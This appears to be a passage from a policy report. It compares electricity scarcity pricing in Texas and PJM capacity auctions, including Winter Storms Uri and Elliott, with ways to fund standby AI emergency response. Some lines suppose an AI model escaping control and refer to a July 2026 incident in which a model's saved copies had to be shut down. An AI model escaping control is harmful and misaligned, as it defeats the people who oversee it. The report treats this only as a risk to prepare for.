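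Each type of reserve now has its own demand curve, according to ESS News' *What to know about ERCOT’s new RTC+B program*. These curves set a higher value on reserves as they become scarcer, as the old formula did, but the $895 calculation no longer describes the market. Yes Energy, a data company, notes that one separate adder remains, which corrects the price when operators take emergency measures outside the market. ERCOT (2025) projected savings of more than $1 billion a year, mostly from better use of existing equipment. The redesign doesn't settle whether investors can count on high prices in a rare disaster, which has been in doubt since the storm of February 2021.

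### Winter Storm Uri

ERCOT warned plant owners on February 8, 2021, that a storm was coming. Ice on wind turbines and falling gas supplies began to reduce output that week. On the evening of February 14, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. Plants then began failing faster than ERCOT could replace their output.

At 1:20 a.m. on February 15, ERCOT ordered its first blackouts. As more plants stopped, the grid's frequency, which shows whether supply matches demand, fell so low that automatic switches would have disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of generation if it had stayed there for nine minutes. It stayed there for more than four. Larger blackouts brought the frequency back up, but the whole Texas grid had come close to collapse. Cramton, who was on ERCOT's board during the storm, estimated in *Fostering Resiliency with Good Market Design* (2022) that restarting the grid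 from nothing would have taken many weeks.

By 7 p.m. ERCOT had cut 20,000 megawatts of demand. Local companies were supposed to rotate the blackouts among neighbourhoods, but the cuts were so deep that many could not. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards, investigated together. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable in Texas for more than two days, equal to nearly half the record winter demand.

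Across Texas and neighbouring states, frozen equipment caused 44 percent of power plant failures and reductions in output, and shortages of natural gas caused 27 percent. Mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell, accounted for another 21 percent. Gas wells and processing plants also froze. Some blackouts cut power to gas facilities, which left generators with even less fuel.

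More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some of them for four days. FERC and NERC counted at least 210 deaths, most of them connected with the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Cramton puts the total at 246. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the damage to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

Those losses suggest that even $9,000 was far too low a value for this kind of blackout. Cramton put the average shortfall at about 10,000 megawatts over four days, or roughly a million megawatt-hours. Dividing the damage by that amount gives $80,000 to $130,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers went without. The calculation is crude, but an hour without heat on the third day of a freeze does more harm than an hour without air conditioning on a summer afternoon.

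### What the price did

The price at first fell to about $1,200 while millions of people had no power, because the pricing rules did not count the demand that ERCOT had cut off. On February 15 the commission ordered ERCOT to correct this, and the price rose to $9,000.

Texas also had a "circuit breaker" to protect customers. Once a typical peak plant had earned three times its yearly cost, the price cap was supposed to drop to $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was higher. The designers had summer in mind, when gas is cheap. During the storm, gas prices rose so far that the formula would have set the cap at about $18,000, so the commission suspended it and kept the price at $9,000.

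ERCOT lifted its last blackout orders just before midnight on February 17 but held the price at the cap until the morning of February 19. Griddy, a retailer, counted 87.5 hours at $9,000, while the Cato Institute reports nearly 72 hours at or near that level.

Buyers that had not secured enough power in advance suffered most. Potomac Economics' *2021 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2022) recorded more than $3 billion that buyers owed ERCOT and did not pay. Brazos, the state's oldest and largest power cooperative, filed for bankruptcy on March 1, and the retailers Just Energy and Griddy followed within two weeks. Griddy charged about 29,000 households the wholesale price and, before the worst of the storm, had urged them to switch suppliers. Some customers reported bills above $15,000. Meanwhile, several pipeline companies and traders made more than $1 billion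 each. The state arranged long-term financing to cover the market's debts, and legislators banned household plans like Griddy's.

### The dispute over repricing

Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market, argued that the price should have come down when the blackouts ended. It put the cost of the delay at $16 billion (Singh, 2021, *Texas grid operator made $16 billion price error during winter storm*, Reuters). Much less money would have changed hands, since many utilities owned plants or had bought power in advance.

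Cramton opposed changing the price afterwards because companies had decided how much to produce and consume based on the published price, and nobody could work out what they would have done at a different price. The grid's remaining reserves were also in poor condition, which might have justified a longer emergency. The commission refused to reprice. All three commissioners resigned within about a month of the storm, the last after it emerged that he had assured investors that the prices would stand.

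The courts took three more years to settle the matter. Luminant, a generator that said it had lost more than $1 billion in the freeze, challenged the $9,000 orders and won in March 2023. That ruling might have forced ERCOT to recalculate bills for most of the storm (Liebmann and Pitts, 2023, *ERCOT Winter Storm Uri Repricing Decision from Third Court of Appeals*). The Texas Supreme Court reversed it 7–0 in June 2024 (Plautz, 2024, *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices*). The law firm Reed Smith notes that the court thought repricing was possible but left the decision to the commission.

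By then Texas had set the cap at $2,000 for the rest of 2021 and $5,000 from January 2022. ERCOT also raised the minimum reserve in the formula to 3,000 megawatts, so the adder was lower at its peak but appeared sooner. It now reached $10 with 9,300 megawatts in reserve, compared with 6,720 before the storm. ERCOT estimates that $10 covers the cost of starting a typical gas turbine. The changes replaced some of the owners' rare, enormous payments with smaller, more frequent ones.

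Other regulators have moved in the opposite direction. RTO Insider reported that federal regulators allowed MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, to raise its value of lost load from $3,500 to $10,000.

### Why plants failed at $9,000

In theory, plant owners had a large incentive to keep running. Cramton calculates that a 1,000-megawatt gas plant that ran through all 103 hours of the crisis would have earned $927 million, about as much as a new plant costs to build. If it had sold its power in advance and then failed to run, it would have owed the same amount.

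Owners could have known such a freeze was possible. Cramton cites a study of Texas winters since 1950 that found comparable cold in 1962, 1983 and 1989. With 2021, that makes four severe freezes in 72 years. If each had paid $927 million, being able to run through them would have been worth about $50 million a year to the owner of that plant. Yet 26 generating units in Texas had no winter plan, and across the wider region 81 percent of the freezing failures happened at temperatures owners had said their plants could withstand. Federal investigators had recommended better preparation after the 2011 freeze.

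High prices may have failed to buy winter readiness because the reward was too rare to influence owners. Owners did respond to high prices in summer, when a heatwave tests their plants almost every year. Littlechild and Kiesling report that breakdowns at the summer peak fell, as does Cramton. A winter payment that might come once in 18 years was easier to ignore, especially when ERCOT used the milder 2011 storm as its worst case. This fits the account by Mays and colleagues, in which risk alone can keep owners from preparing for rare events.

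Cramton blames the gas supply instead. Texas had enough power plants, he argues, but many had no fuel. Gas production in the state fell by 45 percent as demand surged, and some suppliers could not deliver even though the price of gas rose about a hundredfold. Many of these suppliers avoided paying compensation because their contracts excused failures caused by events outside their control. On this view, a capacity market would have paid the same plants even though they had no gas to run on.

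Littlechild and Kiesling also think the pricing system did its main job, since it had attracted enough plants. They criticise the commission for keeping the price at a level meant to persuade investors to build new plants, when a much lower price would have kept existing plants running. ERCOT's engineers had practised for blackouts and knew what to do, while the officials in charge of the price seemed unsure of their options. Littlechild and Kiesling recommend including the pricing rules in future emergency drills.

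Robert Bradley, a free-market critic they discuss, thinks this is too easy on the system. He calls the blackout a failure of government planning, wants to abolish ERCOT, and asks "Why $9,000 per MWh – and for so long?" Large industrial customers argued, more practically, that when a disaster has physically disabled much of the market, a very high price brings in little extra power and may not encourage investment either. They proposed capping the price at $2,000 in such events and letting generators claim back any higher costs they could prove.

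Frozen gas supplies explain only part of the disaster. According to federal investigators' regional figures, freezing at the plants caused more failures than the gas shortage did, and gas generators were mainly at fault in the Cato Institute's account. But paying power plants more would not have thawed frozen gas wells, and neighbouring grids with other payment designs lost plants in the same cold. A different payment design might still have helped. For example, a contract could have required plants to keep fuel on site, as Texas later did for some of them. FERC and NERC recommended mandatory cold-weather standards and a way for owners to recover the cost of meeting them.

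The law has added little to the financial penalty generators face for failing. In March 2026, the Texas Supreme Court let stand the dismissal of claims against generators in litigation involving 20,000 plaintiffs, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), which represented the generator Luminant.

### Emergency prices for AI

In AI, scarcity pricing could mean a response firm charging an emergency fee far above its normal rate, a government promising to pay responders generously after the event, or developers bidding against other customers for computing power in a crisis. Nobody appears to have tried any of these, so the effects below are inferred from electricity markets.

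Bidding for compute comes closest to the Texas system, because chips are fairly interchangeable and a provider can measure their use by the hour. A provider that keeps a chip idle when it could rent it out for $3 an hour gives up about $26,000 a year. If it expects one six-day emergency every ten years, it must charge about $1,825 an hour during those six days to recover the lost rent, roughly 600 times the ordinary price.

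A high price could also free chips that are already in use, if other customers agree to give theirs up. But it could not produce vetted software or permission to examine dangerous material, just as it could not run a power plant that has no gas. In July 2026, safeguards on commercial models held up Hugging Face's investigators. Bidding would also favour whoever had the most money, which might be the company that caused the emergency rather than the one under attack.

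With emergency fees, a supplier that the buyer cannot do without can name its price, a problem Texas also has to guard against. Potomac Economics found that at least one supplier was indispensable in more than 70 percent of hours with high demand, although it saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the storm. If only one or two firms could contain an escaped model, at least one would be indispensable in nearly every AI emergency. A firm paid by the day would also gain if a crisis dragged on.

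Somebody would have to decide when the emergency began and ended. In Texas, the market monitor calculated that $16 billion depended on a disagreement over about a day and a half. The July incident would have been just as hard to date. A responder charging by the day could have argued that it ended when OpenAI blocked the test, or nine days later when staff shut down the last saved version of a model.

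### Why nobody would lend against the payment

The hypothetical response team costs $80 million a year, so if an emergency came on average once in fifty years, it would need a fee of $4 billion per emergency to cover its running costs. With a 2 percent chance of an emergency each year, the chance of ten years without any income is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. After those ten years, the team would have spent $800 million. If it had borrowed the money at 8 percent interest, it would owe about $1.16 billion. The chance that it would earn nothing in fifty years is about 36 percent.

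Lending to a power plant is much safer than lending to a response team. Even in 2020, a poor year, a peak plant in Texas could have covered nearly half its yearly cost, and if the owner defaults, the lender can sell the plant. A response team earns nothing in a quiet year, and its main asset is its staff, who can resign. The lender would also have to believe that the team could handle the emergency, that someone would declare it, and that whoever owed the $4 billion would still be solvent. In Texas, buyers went bankrupt during the storm that made their bills so large.

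The lender also has to consider the politician who would have to approve the payment. If the emergency came in the team's first year, the government would be paying $4 billion for a service that had cost $80 million. After ten quiet years, the payment would still be five times what the team had spent. The calculation is sound, because the fee also has to cover the decades without an emergency, but that would be hard to explain to people who had just lived through a disaster. In Texas, callers complained to the commission about price gouging during the storm.

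Hogan had warned years before the storm that investors would build less if they expected future regulators to abandon high prices. The evidence from Texas is mixed. The commission enforced the $9,000 price at the worst moment, and the courts eventually upheld it, but generators and buyers waited three years for certainty. The state also cut the cap to $5,000 for every later storm, so anyone who built a plant afterwards could not expect the prices that owners collected in 2021. The Cato Institute's account questions whether even the $5,000 price is politically credible. An AI response team that expects one payment in fifty years has no earlier payment to fall back on if the government changes its mind.

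Raising the fee might not help. To make up for a 50% chance of not being paid, the team would need a promise of $8 billion, which a government is more likely to break than a smaller one. If the chance of collecting falls to 25%, the team can still expect an average of only $40 million a year, half its costs.

A government could make its promise believable by putting the $4 billion in a protected fund beforehand. At a 4 percent return, though, the fund would earn $160 million a year, enough to pay for two such teams. A government that can set aside that much would do better to pay the team directly.

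Smaller, more frequent payments, like those under the formula Texas adopted after the storm, would be more credible. Forty minor incidents a year at $2 million each would cover the $80 million and give lenders a record of earnings to examine. The team would also get practice, but it might become skilled at routine break-ins and remain unprepared for an escaped model, much as Texas generators were ready for summer heat but not for a long freeze. It could also be busy with a paying customer when the serious emergency began.

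The response team could instead sell its services in advance, as some generators sell their power. Its customers would together pay $80 million a year and owe nothing extra in an emergency, and the team would owe them a large penalty if it failed to respond. Finding those customers could be difficult. *Resource Adequacy in ERCOT* (Medlock and Hung, 2022) describes a workshop where participants said that Texas electricity retailers tend to buy too little backup because they don't bear the full cost of a blackout. AI companies have the same reason to buy too little. But a lender could at least see income every year, because customers would pay for the team's availability whether or not an emergency came.

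## Paying in advance for availability through capacity auctions

A capacity auction gives the owner of a spare power plant the steady income that lenders want. PJM has held such auctions since 2007, and they now cover a region of about 67 million people. For years PJM bought more capacity than its target, at low prices. In the last two auctions, it bought nearly all the capacity offered, at the highest price the rules allowed, and still fell short of its target.

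### From the target to the price

PJM starts by working out how much capacity the region needs to meet the "1 in 10" standard. For the year beginning in June 2028, PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) put the necessary margin at 20 percent above peak demand. Its figures imply a forecast peak of about 166,000 megawatts, so the region would need about 199,000 megawatts of plants. Some plants will break down or run out of fuel in an emergency, so PJM accredits only the part of each plant's capacity that it considers dependable. After that discount, which averaged 22 percent, the target was 156,013 accredited megawatts.

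PJM then needs a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each possible quantity. In most markets the curve reflects buyers' choices, but households don't choose how much spare capacity to buy, so PJM draws the curve itself and FERC approves it. PJM starts from a new plant's "missing money", which is the plant's yearly cost minus what it would earn by selling energy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new plant costs $130,000 a year per megawatt and can expect to earn $40,000 from selling energy. That leaves a shortfall of $90,000 a year, or about $247 a day. If PJM counts 79 percent of the plant's capacity as dependable, the owner needs about $312 a day for each accredited megawatt to cover the shortfall.

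In a small market with a target of 1,000 accredited megawatts, the curve might set a price of $312 if sellers offered exactly that amount, a higher price if they offered less, and zero once they offered 1,080. If they offered 1,040 megawatts cheaply, the price would be $156. Without the slope, one plant too many would make the price collapse, and one too few would send it to its limit. The slope makes sellers' income steadier and gives a large owner less to gain from keeping a plant out of the auction.

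Owners offer their capacity at a price per megawatt per day, and most existing plants have to take part. Businesses can also sell a promise to cut their own use in an emergency. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when the next one is priced above the curve. Every winner receives the same price, including those who would have accepted less. PJM normally holds the auction more than three years before the capacity is needed, which leaves time to build, but it is behind schedule and held the latest one only 23 months ahead.

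### One bill from July 2026

The July 2026 auction set a price of $325 per accredited megawatt per day, and PJM bought 138,318 megawatts:

$325 × 365 days × 138,318 megawatts = $16.4 billion

Each accredited megawatt will therefore earn $118,625 for the year, even if nobody calls on it. PJM charges electricity retailers according to their customers' share of peak demand, and the retailers pass the cost on.

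PJM secured about 0.9 accredited kilowatts for each kilowatt of forecast peak demand, including capacity that utilities arrange for themselves. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak therefore needs about 2.7 accredited kilowatts, which at $118.63 each cost $320 a year, or $27 a month. At the price for the year from June 2024, the same capacity would have cost less than $30 for the year. Many customers will pay a different amount, because retailers that own plants or bought capacity earlier don't pay the auction price for that capacity (PJM, 2026).

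### Four expensive auctions

| Year from June | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve margin PJM secured | Target margin | Auction total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34.13 | 20.3% | 14.9% | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |
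| 2028 | $325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |

PJM fell about 6,500 megawatts short of its target in the December 2025 auction, which covered the year from June 2027, and 6,831 megawatts short in the July 2026 auction. These were the first region-wide shortfalls in the market's history. PJM will have to run the grid with thinner reserves than its own standard requires, though blackouts aren't certain.

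High prices brought in very little new supply. According to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, capacity from new plants and upgrades fell from 2,668 megawatts to 774 and then 525 over three auctions. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame permits, a worldwide shortage of equipment and the auction itself in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a study by New Jersey's utility regulator. The auction guarantees a price for only one year, while developers worry that the forecast data centres won't appear or that PJM will rewrite the rules. They conclude that one-year prices alone can't attract enough investment.

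Much of the new demand comes from data centres. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates their effect by working out what each auction would have cost without them. It attributed $6.3 billion of the July 2026 total to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total over four auctions (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Most of this money pays for expected demand. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for data centres not yet built.

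After prices jumped, PJM agreed with the region's governors and FERC on a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions. In January 2026 the White House and the governors asked PJM to extend the cap, and in February PJM's board agreed to keep both limits for two more auctions (S&P Global, 2026).

PJM has calculated that without the cap, the price in July would have been about $555 in most of the region and $777 in northern Illinois. The total cost would have risen by $13.3 billion, to $29.7 billion, and PJM would have bought only 77 more megawatts. In the short run, then, the cap saved customers money with almost no loss of capacity. But the calculation uses offers that owners made knowing about the cap, so it can't show how many plants they would have planned if they had expected $555 for years. PJM itself warns that the cap can reduce investment.

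Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy calls the danger "an intervention doom loop" in Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). It resembles the "credibility trap" that PJM described in May.

### The emergency purchase

The White House and the governors also asked PJM to buy new capacity for data centres before October 2026, on 15-year terms, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure political intervention becomes a market reality*. PJM's board approved a design in July, which PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) explains. Unlike in the ordinary auction, only new supply can take part, and each winner receives the price it asked for instead of a common one. The average price can't exceed $555 per megawatt-day.

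The contract guarantees that price by settling the difference between it and the ordinary auction price. If a developer asked for $500, customers would add $175 when the auction price was $325, and the developer would give back $50 if the auction price later rose to $550. A developer that finishes late pays a charge of 20 percent of its contract price on the missing capacity, and after three years of delay it loses the contract. But a plant could qualify with a starting date as late as June 2032, four years after the start of the shortage it was meant to cover.

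PJM has not yet bought anything this way. On September 29 FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly because of disagreement over who should pay. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives the new timetable, with bids in March 2027 and results in May. Under the revised plan, PJM aims to charge the large users whose growth created the shortage.

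The delay may prove useful. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts of data-centre demand, and analysts at Jefferies think the purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the $555 limit, the larger purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year and the smaller one $128 million, including whatever the ordinary auction price would cover. If PJM had bought on its original schedule, it might have committed customers to the larger sum for 15 years.

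Britain has offered long contracts since its first capacity auction in 2014. New plants can fix their price for up to 15 years, while existing plants usually receive one-year agreements. The main auction is held about four years before the capacity is needed, and a smaller one about a year before lets officials correct their forecast. Unlike PJM's emergency purchase, the British system lets old and new plants compete in the same auction and pays them the same price. In 2014 that price was £19.40 per kilowatt per year, or about £53 per megawatt-day.

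Long contracts help a developer borrow, but customers then pay for forecasting mistakes for longer. The utility company Exelon, by contrast, has asked FERC to order PJM to hold a "prompt" auction, shortly before the capacity is needed, as Howland reported in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (2026). PJM would know much more about demand by then, but nobody would have time to build a plant in response to the price.

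### Reliability options

A reliability option combines a fixed yearly fee with the very high shortage prices of the Texas design. The supplier wins the fee in an auction and in return gives up any income above a set price, called the strike price, on the capacity it has sold.

Suppose the strike price is $300 per megawatt-hour and a shortage pushes the market price to $5,000. The supplier then owes customers the $4,700 difference for every megawatt-hour it has promised. If its plant is running, the supplier earns $5,000 from the market and keeps $300 after paying customers. If the plant has broken down, the supplier still owes the $4,700 but has no sales to pay it from. The supplier therefore has as much reason to keep the plant running as it would in Texas, while customers never pay more than $300 per megawatt-hour for the power the contracts cover.

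Suppliers ask for a larger fee to make up for the income they surrender. If they expect prices of $5,000 per megawatt-hour for ten hours a year, they give up $47,000 per megawatt each year and will want about that much more in advance. Customers pay roughly the same on average, but in equal yearly amounts, and suppliers have a contract to show lenders. Cramton and Stoft helped design a version for New England and saw it as evidence that the rival designs were converging. Ireland and Italy use versions today.

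Suppliers still bear risk. In 80 hours of shortage at $5,000, a plant that never ran would owe $376,000 per megawatt, and a storm that disabled many plants at once could bankrupt their owners. A government could limit those debts to make bankruptcy less likely, but owners would then have less reason to prepare.

An AI response team that sold its services in advance would have a similar contract, but it would have to state how much the team owed for failing to respond, because there would be no market price from which to calculate the amount.

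### Objections to capacity auctions

Critics say that capacity auctions buy too much. PJM exceeded its target in every auction for the years from June 2018 to June 2024, and for the year starting in June 2020 it had a reserve margin of 23.3 percent against a target of 15.5 percent. Defenders can point out that the surplus was fairly cheap, because the sloping demand curve means the price falls as supply grows. The whole auction for the year starting in June 2024 cost $2.2 billion.

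That defence fails when an inflated forecast is the cause, because PJM then buys too much capacity at a high price. Data-centre companies often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, and most current requests may never lead to a connection, according to a commentary in RTO Insider. In November 2026, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They said going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily. The people who set the target also have a reason to aim high, because the public is more likely to blame them for a blackout than for a few extra dollars on each bill.

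Critics also complain that most of the money goes to plants that would have stayed open anyway. In July 2026, new plants and upgrades won about $62 million of the $16.4 billion. But some old plants need the payment, and PJM can't easily tell which. Coal capacity fell by 2,941 megawatts in that auction even at the maximum price, mostly because plants were closing or switching to gas. If PJM paid only for new capacity, owners might close working plants and build replacements that added no capacity overall. Investors in new plants also want to know that the income will continue once their plants are old. The emergency purchase abandons the principle of paying old and new capacity alike, and developers might now stay out of ordinary auctions in the hope of a better offer later.

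Large sellers can also raise the price by holding capacity back. PJM tests for this by checking whether it could meet its needs without a given seller and the two largest others. In July 2026 the entire region failed the test, so PJM limited the price every existing plant could ask for. But the market monitor contends that a limit set too high in 2018 let sellers overcharge customers by $2.7 billion, or 41.5 percent, as RTO Insider reported in *PJM Proposing 2-Month Capacity Auction Delay*.

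The objection about who writes the rules is harder to answer. PJM's members include companies that own plants and companies that buy power, and small technical changes can move billions of dollars between them. Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM’s Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025) attributes part of the first price jump to a new accreditation method and part to PJM leaving two sets of plants out of the auction while paying them separately to stay open, which made supply look scarcer. Joint Consumer Advocates (2024), a group of state officials and consumer organisations, complained to FERC that prices had reached record levels although supply was adequate. By July 2026, PJM was entering such plants in the auction at a price of zero.

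That correction suggests the checks can work, if slowly. FERC has to approve the rules, and the monitor publishes its criticisms. But PJM's members failed to agree on rules for data centres in late 2025 after months of talks, according to Policy Gradients' *Standby, or Stand Firm*. *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026) describes broad support for making PJM's board more independent, possibly by reducing the members to an advisory role.

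### What an AI auction would need

Nobody appears to have tried or proposed a capacity auction for AI emergencies. Such an auction would need a buyer, several competing sellers, a product that both sides can define, and somebody to decide how much to buy.

No kind of AI standby capacity has a buyer. PJM can promise to pay suppliers because its rules require retailers to contribute. For AI, a government could be the buyer, or AI companies could form a pool with binding contributions. The pool would need to stop members from leaving after a few years without an emergency. Under the July design for PJM's emergency purchase, a utility must settle its remaining obligations before leaving PJM, and retailers must post money in advance as security.

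Somebody would also have to decide how much capacity to buy. PJM can calculate this from long records of demand and plant failures, which AI lacks. The buyer could instead pick a scenario, such as two simultaneous investigations as large as METR's in July 2026, and buy enough for that. Nobody would have to agree on a probability, but the choice of scenario would determine the bill, much as data-centre forecasts do in PJM. AI companies would benefit from a small target, as plant owners do from a large one, which is a reason to give the decision to someone outside the industry.

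| | Response hours | Evaluation compute | Shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a contract define it? | Hours and arrival time, but not skill | Mostly | Only separately for each system |
| Could several sellers compete? | A few | Probably | Rarely |
| Could a scenario set the quantity? | Roughly | Yes | No, since every running copy needs a control |
| Does a buyer exist? | No | No | No |

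Evaluation compute comes closest to meeting the conditions. A contract could specify the type of chip, how quickly the supplier must hand it over, for how long, and which vetted software it must run. Suppose a buyer wants 10,000 chips on standby and receives these invented offers:

| Supplier | Chips offered | Price per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | $2,000 |
| B | 3,000 | $5,000 |
| C | 5,000 | $9,000 |
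| D | 4,000 | $26,000 |

The buyer takes all the chips from A and B and 3,000 from C. The price is $9,000 per chip, and the bill is $90 million a year. If C stays out, the buyer needs 3,000 chips from D, the price rises to $26,000, and the bill rises to $260 million. A company that owned both A and C could earn an extra $68 million a year on A's chips by withholding C's. An AI auction would therefore need limits on offers, as PJM's does, unless many more companies took part. The buyer should also avoid depending, as METR had to in July, on chips that belong to the company under investigation.

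A contract for response hours could require ten trained people to arrive within four hours and stay for up to thirty days. But the buyer couldn't easily measure how good they were, and an auction that chose the cheapest qualified team would favour teams that barely met the requirements. There are also few likely sellers, since even METR's small inquiry drew on two organisations, and a team that one AI company has cleared to enter its systems may be no use at another. The buyer would probably do better to compare a handful of teams on quality and negotiate the fee. Auctions might work for more standard services, such as recovering data after a break-in, where many security firms already compete.

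If some capabilities only work together, a buyer that auctions each one separately could end up with an incomplete set. It could instead ask for bids on the whole set, but fewer organisations could offer that.

Contract length also matters more for AI than for most power plants. PJM's prices were low when it had plenty of existing plants to choose from, but its one-year prices have recently failed to attract new ones. An AI auction would start with very few trained teams, so it would have to attract new ones from the outset. Contracts of perhaps three to five years would give an organisation time to hire and train staff, though a buyer might want the right to cancel if the team performed badly in drills.

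Shutdown capability is the least suited to a capacity auction. A control that stops one company's models can't replace a missing control at another company, and usually only the company running the system, or the data centre that hosts it, can install one. The auction would therefore have a single seller, who could ask for almost any price. A regulator would do better to require each developer to build the control and prove that it works. Outside firms could still compete to design or inspect the controls, but that would be an ordinary purchase of services.

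## Whether capacity that was paid for is there when called

PJM pays power plants to be available when called. Before Winter Storm Elliott hit in December 2022, PJM had awarded $3.97 billion in capacity payments for the year. On December 23 it expected to have about 158,000 megawatts available, against a forecast peak of 127,000. By the next morning, nearly a quarter of the region's generating fleet had failed.

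### Winter Storm Elliott

A forced outage is the unplanned failure of a plant that was supposed to be available. In a normal PJM winter, forced outages affect about 4.7 percent of capacity, and recent cold spells had raised that to between 5 and 10 percent. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), the rate during Elliott passed 24 percent. Temperatures fell faster than they had in at least ten years, and demand on December 23 peaked about 9,000 megawatts above the forecast.

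Other kinds of standby capacity did even worse. Before dawn on December 24, PJM called on businesses that had agreed to cut their electricity use in an emergency. It expected a cut of about 7,400 megawatts and got about 2,400. It also called on plants that were already running and had agreed to raise their output within ten minutes. They delivered 17 percent of what PJM had assigned them.

PJM still avoided blackouts. If it had lost another large plant or its imports from New York, it would have considered lowering the voltage, and after that it could have done little except cut customers off. Two utilities to the south, Duke and the Tennessee Valley Authority, did cut customers off, but PJM had a much larger surplus to draw on. *Accreditation, Performance, and Credit Risk in Electricity Capacity Markets* (Mays and Macey, 2023) puts PJM's reserve margin at the start of that winter at about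 46 percent, roughly three times its target. The weather also helped. Jim Robb, the head of NERC, thought New York City's gas service would very probably have been disrupted if Christmas Day had not been warmer, according to World Energy.

Published totals for the failures differ widely because they count different things.

| Megawatts | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| Up to 36,000 | Shortfall on which PJM charged penalties, after it had excused some plants |
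| About 41,000 | PJM's estimate of forced outages at the morning peak on December 24 |
| About 47,000 | Forced outages, plants that started late, and hydro plants that had no chance to refill their reservoirs (PJM sometimes uses this figure for forced outages alone) |
| About 57,000 | All PJM capacity that was unavailable for any reason |
| Nearly 90,000 | Unplanned losses at one time across the whole region the storm affected, of which PJM was only part |

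Gas plants accounted for about 70 percent of PJM's outages and coal plants for about 16 percent. Most of the gas plants failed because their own equipment froze or broke. A lack of gas disabled about 11,000 megawatts of capacity in the worst hour, as production in the Appalachian gas fields fell by roughly 30 percent. After the Texas storm of 2021, PJM had asked Appalachian producers whether they could suffer similar losses, and they replied that their equipment was much better protected against cold.

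### The penalties

PJM had a similar failure in January 2014, when 22 percent of its capacity failed in a cold spell. The plants' owners paid $38.9 million in penalties, or 0.6 percent of their capacity revenue. PJM had been judging plants over so many hours that good performance on ordinary days hid failures in critical hours. It introduced much larger penalties in 2016, and the American Public Power Association describes Elliott as the first wide-scale use of those penalties.

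The new penalty starts from a new plant's missing money:

hourly penalty per missing megawatt = new plant's yearly missing money ÷ 30

PJM assumed 30 emergency hours a year. In most of the region the missing money came to about $90,000 per megawatt, and dividing that by 30 gives a penalty of about $3,000 per megawatt for each hour. PJM reduces each plant's obligation if the grid needs less than the full amount of capacity it bought. During Elliott the grid needed 82 percent of that amount on average. The emergency lasted about 23 hours, so a plant that was absent throughout owed about $57,000 per megawatt.

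The total came to $1.8 billion, which was 46 times the 2014 figure but only 83 percent of what the suppliers that fell short were due for the year. As a group, they would have kept the other 17 percent after failing in a major emergency.

Many owners complained to FERC that prices during much of the storm had not looked like emergency prices, and warned that the penalties could bankrupt some of them. FERC later approved a settlement that reduced the penalties and ended the complaints (PJM, *Winter Storm Elliott Info*).

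Capacity failed at a slightly higher rate after penalties increased, 24 percent in 2022 compared with 22 percent in 2014. But the 2022 storm, Elliott, brought an unusually sudden freeze, and the larger penalties may have reduced fuel shortages. Gas shortages disabled about 19 percent of gas capacity in 2014 and 13 percent in 2022.

The penalties may also have been too rare to change much. *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023) reports that only three of the ten highest winter peaks before Elliott coincided with an emergency that would have triggered penalties, all in January 2014. An owner who expected a storm like Elliott once every seven years would have expected to pay about $8,000 a year per megawatt for failing to deliver, far below the $90,000 the formula was meant to put at risk. New England's grid operator has acknowledged the same weakness in its own penalties.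 An owner who arranges extra fuel for an emergency wastes the money in most years.

### One gas plant under both sets of rules

Aagaard and Kleit (2021), in *The 2021 ERCOT Power Crisis. Capacity Markets Would Not Have Helped*, calculate what a one-megawatt gas plant would lose by failing during a 70-hour freeze. In their example, gas is so expensive that the plant costs $2,000 an hour to run. In Texas it could sell its power for $9,000 an hour, so by failing it would lose $7,000 an hour in profit, or $490,000 over the whole freeze.

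Their version of a PJM-style market caps the energy price at $2,000. The plant makes no profit from running, but if it fails, it loses its capacity payment for the year, about $75,000. PJM's actual rules in December 2022 were tougher. The regional energy price could reach $3,700, and the penalty could exceed the plant's capacity payment, up to a yearly limit of about $135,000 per megawatt. The last row of the table applies those rules to the same 70 hours.

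| Rules | Energy profit lost by failing | Payment lost or penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, February 2021 | $490,000 | None | $490,000 |
| PJM-style market in Aagaard and Kleit's example | None | About $75,000 | About $75,000 |
| PJM, December 2022 | Up to $119,000 | $135,000 | Up to $254,000 |

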